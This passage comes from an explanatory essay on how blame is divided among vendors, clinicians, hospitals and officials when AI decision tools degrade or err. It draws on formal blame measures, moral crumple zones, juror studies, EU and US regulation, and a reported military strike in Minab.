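| Nurse skips the examination | The update's real record | 2.0% | 0.4% | 1.6 points |
| Vendor releases the update | The update is as good as the old version | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Vendor releases the update | What a test would have shown | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6 points |

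Each party's row depends on what they should have known. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read a warning about patients with a heart condition. They judge him by the beliefs he would have had if he had read it. A vendor that skipped a standard test belongs in the last row for the same reason. The nurse belongs in the first row unless the hospital had told her the update was worse. In the Claude Code dispute, Anthropic knowingly lowered the default effort but didn't know about the bug.

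The measure also accounts for the cost of the better action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner multiply δ by (*N* − extra cost) ÷ *N*, where *N* is larger than any of the costs. A larger *N* makes cost matter less. If *N* is 10 and the nurse could have examined this patient only by leaving a sicker one, at a cost of 6, her 0.8 points fall to 0.32. If testing the update would have cost the vendor 1, its 0.6 points fall to 0.54, which puts its score above the nurse's. The choice of *N* is partly subjective, so two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about who deserves more blame.

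This measure covers only one outcome at a time, which is a weakness in cases like this one, where the vendor's decision affects every patient. If the tool gives 100,000 low scores, the update leads to about 600 more missed deteriorations, while a single skipped examination raises the expected number by at most 0.016. Comparing the total harm requires adding up the effects over all patients.

These scores also don't have to match the earlier accounting split, which attributed a loss of 3.39 points of team accuracy to the tool and 1.73 to a change in use. If the tool became less accurate because of a virus nobody could have foreseen, it still accounts for the 3.39 points, but the vendor deserves no blame for them, at least until it has had time to respond. The 1.73 points may be the fault of managers who cut staffing rather than the nurses.

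### Dividing blame among several people

Some methods divide a fixed amount of blame. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, start with the gap between how well a group did and the best it could have done. *Marginal contribution* assigns each person blame for the improvement they could have made alone. The Shapley value averages the improvement each person adds over all the orders in which people could improve. *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any person or group for more than they could have corrected by themselves.

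For one missed patient, the three methods give these results:

| Method | Vendor or nurse could have prevented it alone | Only both together could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 each, so 2 in total | 0 each |
| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 in total, split in any way | 0 each |

Each method has a drawback. Marginal contribution can assign more blame than there is harm, or none at all when people needed to act together. Max-efficient rationality often assigns very little blame. The Shapley value always accounts for the whole gap, but it can assign more blame to a person who improves, which is a poor incentive.

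Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose that missing information about what people did should never increase their blame. They call this *Blackstone consistency*, after the jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By this rule, a hospital that didn't record whether an alert appeared on the screen can't assume that the nurse ignored it. Penda's managers were in this position after the infant's death in Kenya.

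Another problem is that some measures reduce a party's responsibility if it would have had to change many actions to prevent the harm. A vendor that broke the model, the data feed and the alert rule could then seem less responsible than one that broke only the model. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) proposes measures that rule this out. It also shows that degrees of responsibility depend on how a cause is defined. In a simulated card game, correcting counterintuitive causes changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

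Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider systems in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. If the AI decides a case wrongly, they hold the AI and the designer of the referral mechanism responsible, even if a person would also have got it wrong, because the AI should still have considered asking for help. If the AI refers a case and the person gets it wrong, they hold the person responsible.

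That last rule seems harsh when no one could have handled the case. Holding the AI responsible also does little practical good, since software can't compensate a patient. But the framework does identify the designer who decided when the AI should request help, and a simple search for causes could miss that person.

Each person's blame can also be very small when many people contribute to a harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a group of fishermen whose fish stocks will collapse unless nearly all limit their catch. Each fisherman reasonably expects the others to overfish, so his own restraint would make little difference and his degree of blame is low. Yet as a group they could easily have prevented the collapse. The same could happen if a vendor investigates a fault only after ten hospitals complain, and each hospital expects the others not to complain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave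 open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

### Blaming the nearest person

People often blame whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had known for weeks about the recurring blockage that started the accident.

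Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus had begun replacing this type of sensor but had not yet reached this plane.

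Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made a serious mistake, but objects that news reports focused on them more than on the sensors, the controls and the training. Rules can also focus blame on pilots. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although the autopilot does most of the flying. Under the certification standards, the autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot enough time to take over, so a failed handover counts as the pilot's failure.

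Elish chose famous accidents, so they can't show how often this happens. One counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months looking for the cause. Elish suggests that misplaced blame is more likely right after a highly publicized accident. If so, people may judge a gradual decline in a decision aid more fairly than a single disaster.

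In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people usually can't provide the protection the policies expect of them. Green argues that requiring a person to check the output can make a poor tool seem safe to adopt, and gives its buyers someone else to blame.

In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The three companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough but holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to put the system into use.

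Green finds the same problem in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consider a computed risk score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score has no purpose if it can't affect the sentence, and that if it can, the court should have examined its quality more closely. Before agencies adopt a tool, Green would require them to show that it improves decisions and that the planned oversight works, and then to get public approval.

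One natural reply to both authors is that professionals keep a duty of judgement. Patients can't check a tool themselves, so they depend on a clinician to do it. If following the tool were a complete defence, clinicians would have less reason to look for its mistakes. Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids to a patient with a dialysis catheter, prevented harm by using her own judgement. Elish also accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way.

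But a duty to check is fair only if the person is able to check. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite work arguing that oversight requires enough knowledge, attention and authority, and a real opportunity to intervene. A nurse who has all of these and ignores obvious symptoms should answer for it, however bad the tool was. If she has too many alerts and too little time to examine patients, most of the responsibility belongs to the people who set the alert threshold and staffing levels. In their own list of safety controls, Sebin and Karaman Sebin make clinical leaders and whoever runs the workflow accountable when staff follow bad advice or leave alerts unresolved, but don't list the bedside user.

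### How jurors judge clinicians who use AI

A radiologist who misses something may face more blame if an AI had found it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had failed to see bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI:

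| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its "all clear" results are wrong | About 33% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people often assume AI is perfect and become more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learn that it isn't. An accurate AI could therefore increase a radiologist's legal risk even if it helped find more bleeds overall.

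The order of work also affects whether people blame the radiologist. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, researchers gave 282 people a similar case. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, and 53% when the radiologist had read it twice, though the patient suffered the same injury in both versions. A hospital could therefore lower its legal risk by requiring a second reading, but this result doesn't show that a second reading would find more bleeds.

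Other experiments have tested whether doctors are legally safer if they follow AI advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

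| AI's advice and doctor's response | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints one of the German doctors' ratings as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

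All three groups thought it more reasonable for a doctor to accept the AI's advice to give the standard dose than to reject it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, they rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues call those two ratings statistically equivalent, but their test allowed for a fairly large difference. Among the American participants, the limit was about 0.8 points, more than the 0.71-point gap they found for the standard dose. The researchers also excluded more than 40% of the lay participants they had recruited, for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks.

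These cases were imaginary, and people who answer a survey alone may judge differently from a jury that has heard witnesses and argued about the evidence. The results also concern only the doctor or radiologist, so they can't show how people would divide blame between a clinician, a hospital and a vendor. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) found that people blamed AI and human agents to a similar degree for bail decisions, so the public may be more willing to blame the technology than Elish's examples suggest.

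If real juries behave like these participants, they may encourage clinicians to over-rely on the tool. A clinician risks extra blame for rejecting correct advice, but apparently not for accepting unusual advice that turns out badly. Even after an update makes the tool worse, clinicians could be safest from blame if they keep following it.

### Monitoring that nobody owns

A hospital may also have nobody responsible for noticing a decline. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts in clinical information systems, medicine, computer science, and law or ethics. Most knew that models become less accurate over time, and many could describe a failure, but planned monitoring had revealed hardly any of these failures. One laboratory system had produced wrong results for six months before a researcher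 noticed that the data made no sense.

When the researchers asked who should monitor the tools, people often named someone else. A computer scientist said it was not a machine learning researcher's role to ensure that a tool worked well in use, and thought hospital IT departments were too overwhelmed to do it. A legal expert worried that hospitals leave too much to doctors, and compared this to taking every player except the goalkeeper off a soccer team's field. This resembles the fishermen's problem because each group can reasonably think that its own effort would achieve little without the others.

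Owens and colleagues suggest that some of this ignorance is strategic. Courts don't always hold institutions liable for harms they say they knew nothing about, so a hospital that looks for problems may create evidence against itself. The interviews make this motive plausible but can't establish it. Hospitals may simply lack money and trained staff, and several participants described both problems. The study is also small and relies on what participants chose to say. All of them did some academic research, so ordinary community hospitals may be different.

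One participant proposed copying the rules for American hospital laboratories. Each laboratory must have a named director, who can delegate tasks but has to document how the laboratory tests and oversees its methods, including ones that regulators have already approved. With a similar director for AI tools, everyone would know whom to ask about monitoring, even if other people did some of it.

### What the law requires

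The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties between *providers*, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and *deployers*, who use it in their work. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval. These are the main duties that bear on a decline:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assign people with the training, authority and support to oversee it |
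| Logs | Make the system record events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| After release | Collect and analyze data on performance; correct faults; report serious incidents | Monitor the system as the instructions require; if it seems to pose a risk, suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities |

A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also take on the provider's duties. The Act requires providers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much. So a vendor would have to do more than tell nurses to use their judgement, and a hospital could not meet its duties by assigning oversight to someone with no time for it.

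Under the Act's original timetable, these duties apply from August 2, 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. On either timetable, the duties do not yet cover AI in medical devices. Whether they already cover stand-alone systems depends on whether the delay has been adopted.

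The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Under it, an injured patient can claim compensation from the maker of a defective tool without proving negligence, and the maker can be liable for defects that its own updates introduce.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many clinical AI tools as medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians if they can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption, for instance for some tools that offer a single recommendation. The agency can also approve a plan for future updates, so manufacturers can make those changes without a new application.

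Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and hospitals have reporting duties too. These rules work best when someone can connect an injury to a device. If staff on a ward gradually start to miss more deteriorating patients, they may not be able to tell in which cases the tool was at fault, so nobody may file a report.

The reports that do exist are hard to interpret. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a review in which 16% of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning described actual harm. Another study found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices authorized by the FDA. Neither figure gives the risk to a patient, because the reports don't include how often people used the devices. They also rarely separate a fault in the AI from a fault in the hardware or a problem with how the device was used.

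A patient who sues a doctor in the US or Germany generally has to prove that the doctor failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Causation is often the harder of the two to prove when the patient was already ill. If the hospital kept no record of the tool's output or what appeared on the screen, neither the patient nor the doctor may be able to show what role the tool played.

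### The strike on a school in Minab

The same questions arise in a much graver case from the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the American military used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

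Press reports that cite US officials give several explanations: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Dario Amodei says that a human makes the final decision and that he doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

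These explanations could all be true. An old record could have identified the building as a military target, the software could have passed it on unchanged, and an officer could have approved it without checking. Each would be a but-for cause if correcting it would have prevented the strike. Even if Palantir is right that its software worked as designed, there is still a question about whether it should have warned users that the record was old.

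Investigators would need different evidence for each explanation:

| Explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | The date of the target record, and whether newer information was available |
| Ignored warnings | Who received a warning, when, and whether they could stop the strike |
| Over-reliance on AI | What reviewers checked for themselves, and how long they had |
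| A software fault | What went into the system, what it recommended and what appeared on the screen |

The number of strikes alone can't establish over-reliance. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds, but many people could have reviewed targets at the same time, and planners may have prepared some of them long before the war.

Amodei's point about the final decision matters legally, because the laws of war require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. But it doesn't settle who else could have prevented the deaths. If the officer who approved the strike had only an outdated record and a few seconds, much of the responsibility would lie with those who supplied the record and set the pace. The officer would bear far more of it if he or she had ignored a clear warning. The Pentagon had not released its findings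 by November 26, 2026, so the public could not tell which account was closer to the truth.
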